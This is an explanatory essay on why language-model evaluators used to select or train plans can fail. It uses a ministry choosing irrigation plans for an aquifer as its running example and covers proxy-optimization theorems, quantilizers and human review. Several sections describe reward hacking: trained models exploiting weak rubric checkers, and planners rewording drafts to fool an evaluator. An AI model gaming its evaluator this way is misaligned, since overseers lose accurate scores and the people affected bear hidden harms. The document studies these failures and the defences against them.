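Noise differs from one reading to the next, so repeated readings tend to cancel it out. Bias is the same each time.

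If the misses in the valley example are all noise, three readings nearly solve the problem. The ministry rejects a draft if any reading catches a harm, so a harmful draft gets through with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The chance that none of the 50 harmful drafts gets through rises from 0.5 percent to 95 percent. This rule also rejects more good drafts. If each reading wrongly rejected 5 percent of them, three readings would reject about 14 percent. But that would matter little here, because the ministry needs only one good plan and would still have more than 800 to choose from.

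Now suppose the evaluator catches 45 of the harmful drafts every time and misses the other five every time, perhaps because they describe their wells in terms it doesn't associate with depletion. Its catch rate on a single reading is still 90 percent. But those five drafts will pass however many times the evaluator reads them, and one of them will win. A ministry that knows only the 90 percent figure can't tell which kind of evaluator it has. It would have to check whether the evaluator misses the same drafts on repeated readings.

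Real judges make both kinds of mistake. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on more than 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer about 51 percent of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15 percent of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight, but a third were.

A majority vote makes such errors worse, because it strengthens whatever view most readings already support. Using nine calls to randomly chosen judges instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so the quality of the final choice barely changed. On difficult science questions, however, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The system then chose a correct answer 1.2 percentage points more often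 from four candidates, and 4.8 points more often from 64.

Using several evaluators can remove some of one evaluator's blind spots, but not those they all share. *CARE* (2026) makes this point about reward models trained on the same data. Several of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, for example, came to favour lists. When a plan contains no clue about its groundwater, every evaluator that reads only the plan has the same blind spot.

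### What happens to a variable with no weight?

So far the planners have only chosen among existing drafts, but they could also keep revising a plan to raise its score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how this affects things the score leaves out.

In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. An optimizer raises a proxy for what people want, which depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. Their Theorem 1 states that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

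Suppose the proxy counts the harvest but not the water left in the aquifer, and the optimizer has settled on a plan that leaves some water there. Pumping a little more would allow a slightly larger harvest and so a higher proxy score. The optimizer therefore wouldn't have settled on the original plan, because a higher-scoring one was available.

The theorem doesn't prove that people end up worse off. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. If the optimizer continues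 until diversity and well-being reach their minimum of zero, the total falls to about 14.1, even though the proxy rises throughout.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the losses eventually exceed any limit. It requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help meet the first requirement, because each extra tonne of wheat is worth less while each further metre of lost groundwater does more harm.

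### Does some weight protect the aquifer?

A language-model evaluator violates the theorem's central assumption if it infers variables the plan doesn't state and gives them any weight. Capping the score at 10 violates another assumption, because a plan that already scores 10 gains nothing from pumping more. Choosing among 1,000 drafts is also far from the complete optimization that the theorem requires.

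How much protection a small weight on groundwater gives depends on how groundwater trades off against the harvest. Suppose the correct value of a plan with harvest h and remaining groundwater w is h + 2w, but the evaluator gives groundwater a weight other than 2. In the first case below, each extra unit of harvest uses up more groundwater than the last (h² + w² ≤ 100). In the second, each extra unit uses up one unit of groundwater (h + w ≤ 10). Neither quantity can be negative, and the optimizer finds the highest-scoring plan.

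| Evaluator's weight on groundwater | Rising water cost: groundwater left | Rising water cost: true value | Constant water cost: groundwater left | Constant water cost: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 20.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 (correct) | 8.9 | 22.4 | 10 | 20 |

When the water cost rises, an evaluator that gives groundwater less than half the correct weight still achieves 93 percent of the best possible value. But if the cost is constant, the plan that evaluator scores highest drains the aquifer completely, as it would if the evaluator ignored groundwater.

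The table also assumes that the evaluator has the correct figure for how much groundwater will be left. An evaluator that only reads the plan weighs its own estimate instead, and the optimizer can raise that estimate by changing the text, for example by dropping the word "pumps" or adding a paragraph on careful water management. If the real water level affects the score only through such clues, selecting for high scores no longer protects the aquifer once the clues are gone.

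### Can an evaluator count everything and still choose badly?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work to proxies that increase with every attribute people care about, but may trade those attributes off differently than people do. An evaluator fits this description if it accounts for every relevant variable and scores each in the right direction, but gives them the wrong weights.

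The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of plans that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible outcomes are bounded and at least one frontier plan has a true value of η or less, some proxy of this kind will bring the true value down to η or below as optimization grows stronger, whatever method the optimizer uses. No such proxy exists if every frontier plan has a true value above η.

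Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent trained to optimize for the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both, but it could still spend its whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them, because that outcome is also on the frontier. In the valley, the equivalent is the plan with a harvest of 10 and no groundwater.

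An evaluator that counts every attribute avoids some bad outcomes. It would never choose a plan that wasted the water and produced no harvest, because other plans are better in both respects. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if no other feasible outcome matches or beats that one on every attribute. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but unnatural.

The theorem is a reason to examine the worst plan on the frontier as well as the evaluator's weights. If the ministry enforces a ban on any plan that lowers the water table by more than half a metre a year, it removes the end of the frontier where the aquifer runs dry, so an evaluator with the wrong weights can do much less damage.

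Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that agree with people about nearly every outcome. In one example, two trains approach a junction with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0 chooses the crash. For a continuous range of outcomes, they prove that a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how strictly people limit how often and how much it disagrees with them about other outcomes.

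These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real evaluators fail under optimization.

### What happens in training against a judge?

Training can push plans toward high scores more strongly than choosing among drafts, because the planner learns what the judge rewards. In the vocabulary experiment described earlier, training against an incomplete and partly wrong answer key lowered a model's accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied longer answers to medical and science questions. A model with 7 billion parameters was trained to satisfy lists of criteria, with another language model checking its answers.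 A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same criteria.

With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Near the start of training on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied since the previous test. By the end, they rejected 65 percent. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

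About 35 percent of the mistaken credits came from the checker treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it, sometimes by inferring a required claim. This is a risk for an evaluator that fills in what a plan leaves out, since a planner can learn to benefit from generous guesses.

Using a stronger checker didn't make up for what the criteria omitted. After the model's medical training with that checker, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the weight in the lists of criteria was on things an answer should contain, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including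 more incorrect ones.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem because qualities the criteria barely covered got worse as the score improved. However, those qualities stayed well above their minimum, and the overall decline was much smaller with the stronger checker than with the weak one. The researchers trained only once in each setting, and other language models supplied all the quality ratings. If those models miss the same flaws as the checkers, the real decline could be larger.

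Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern over time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Claude's score rose to a peak of 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points after its peak.

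They then left out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always used. Leaving out about half reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't reward anything missing from the list.

### Can planners search less?

Some defenders of language-model evaluators expect planners that are themselves language models to stay close to ordinary human plans, and so avoid the extreme plans that the theorems describe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this some support by showing that small improvements in an incomplete proxy also improve the true value if the proxy counts the attributes that matter most at the time, relative to the resources they use, and the optimizer wastes nothing. That is why the website's value rose at first. In the valley, the argument holds while groundwater is plentiful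 and food is scarce, but not if the aquifer is already close to collapse and the evaluator ignores it.

Staying close to human plans also doesn't help when ordinary plans cause the harm. The 50 harmful drafts could all be the kind of irrigation scheme that engineers have proposed many times. And a planner can move away from ordinary plans during training. The usual training objective penalizes moving far from the original model, which slows this down but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

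Planners can also deliberately limit the search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs such a limit on principle, because a proxy always differs from the goal. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. If the ministry chose at random from the 100 highest-scoring drafts, an average of five would be harmful, so the risk would be about 5 percent instead of 99.5. The ministry would usually give up some quality. The benefit depends on harmful drafts being rare. If training against the evaluator had made half of the 1,000 drafts harmful, about 50 harmful ones would pass, and the risk would be 50 percent.

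The equivalent in training is to stop early. Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical model would have scored higher with Claude if they had stopped near step 240. GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show this, so a developer needs another measure to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose comparing how likely the model is to write a given answer with and without the criteria in its prompt, which requires no outside judge. In all four of their main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

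### Updating the evaluator and checking its choices

People can also correct an evaluator when a harmful plan gets through. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, they regularly change the proxy to count whichever attributes matter most at that point. If the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, every round is an improvement. But people have to see the current state of the world before each update, and damage to an aquifer may not be obvious for decades.

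Updating can start before anyone builds anything. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faults in a list of criteria before training begins, and *CARE* warns that a list that never changes during training remains open to new ways of exploiting it. If the ministry can name a harm, it can require a forecast of it and reject any plan without one, as in the disclosure argument. But if the five drafts that passed each omit a different harm, correcting the evaluator to catch the winner's omission lets the next harmful draft win. The ministry might need five rounds of correction before it gets a safe plan.

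Human review of the winning plan is valuable because the ministry can investigate one plan in ways that would be impractical for 1,000 drafts, such as sending an engineer to measure the wells. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of the harmful plans that the evaluator missed. If the ministry approves no plan when the reviewer rejects the winner, the chance of approving a harmful plan falls from 99.5 percent to about 20 percent.

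The ministry's response to a rejection matters just as much. If it moves on to the next-highest score, that plan is probably harmful too, since the harmful drafts that passed are all at the top. Each of the 50 has a 2 percent chance of getting past both the evaluator and the reviewer. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, and the ministry would approve it before reaching any good plan. It would do better to treat the first rejection as evidence of a fault in the evaluator, correct the fault, and rescore all the drafts before choosing another.
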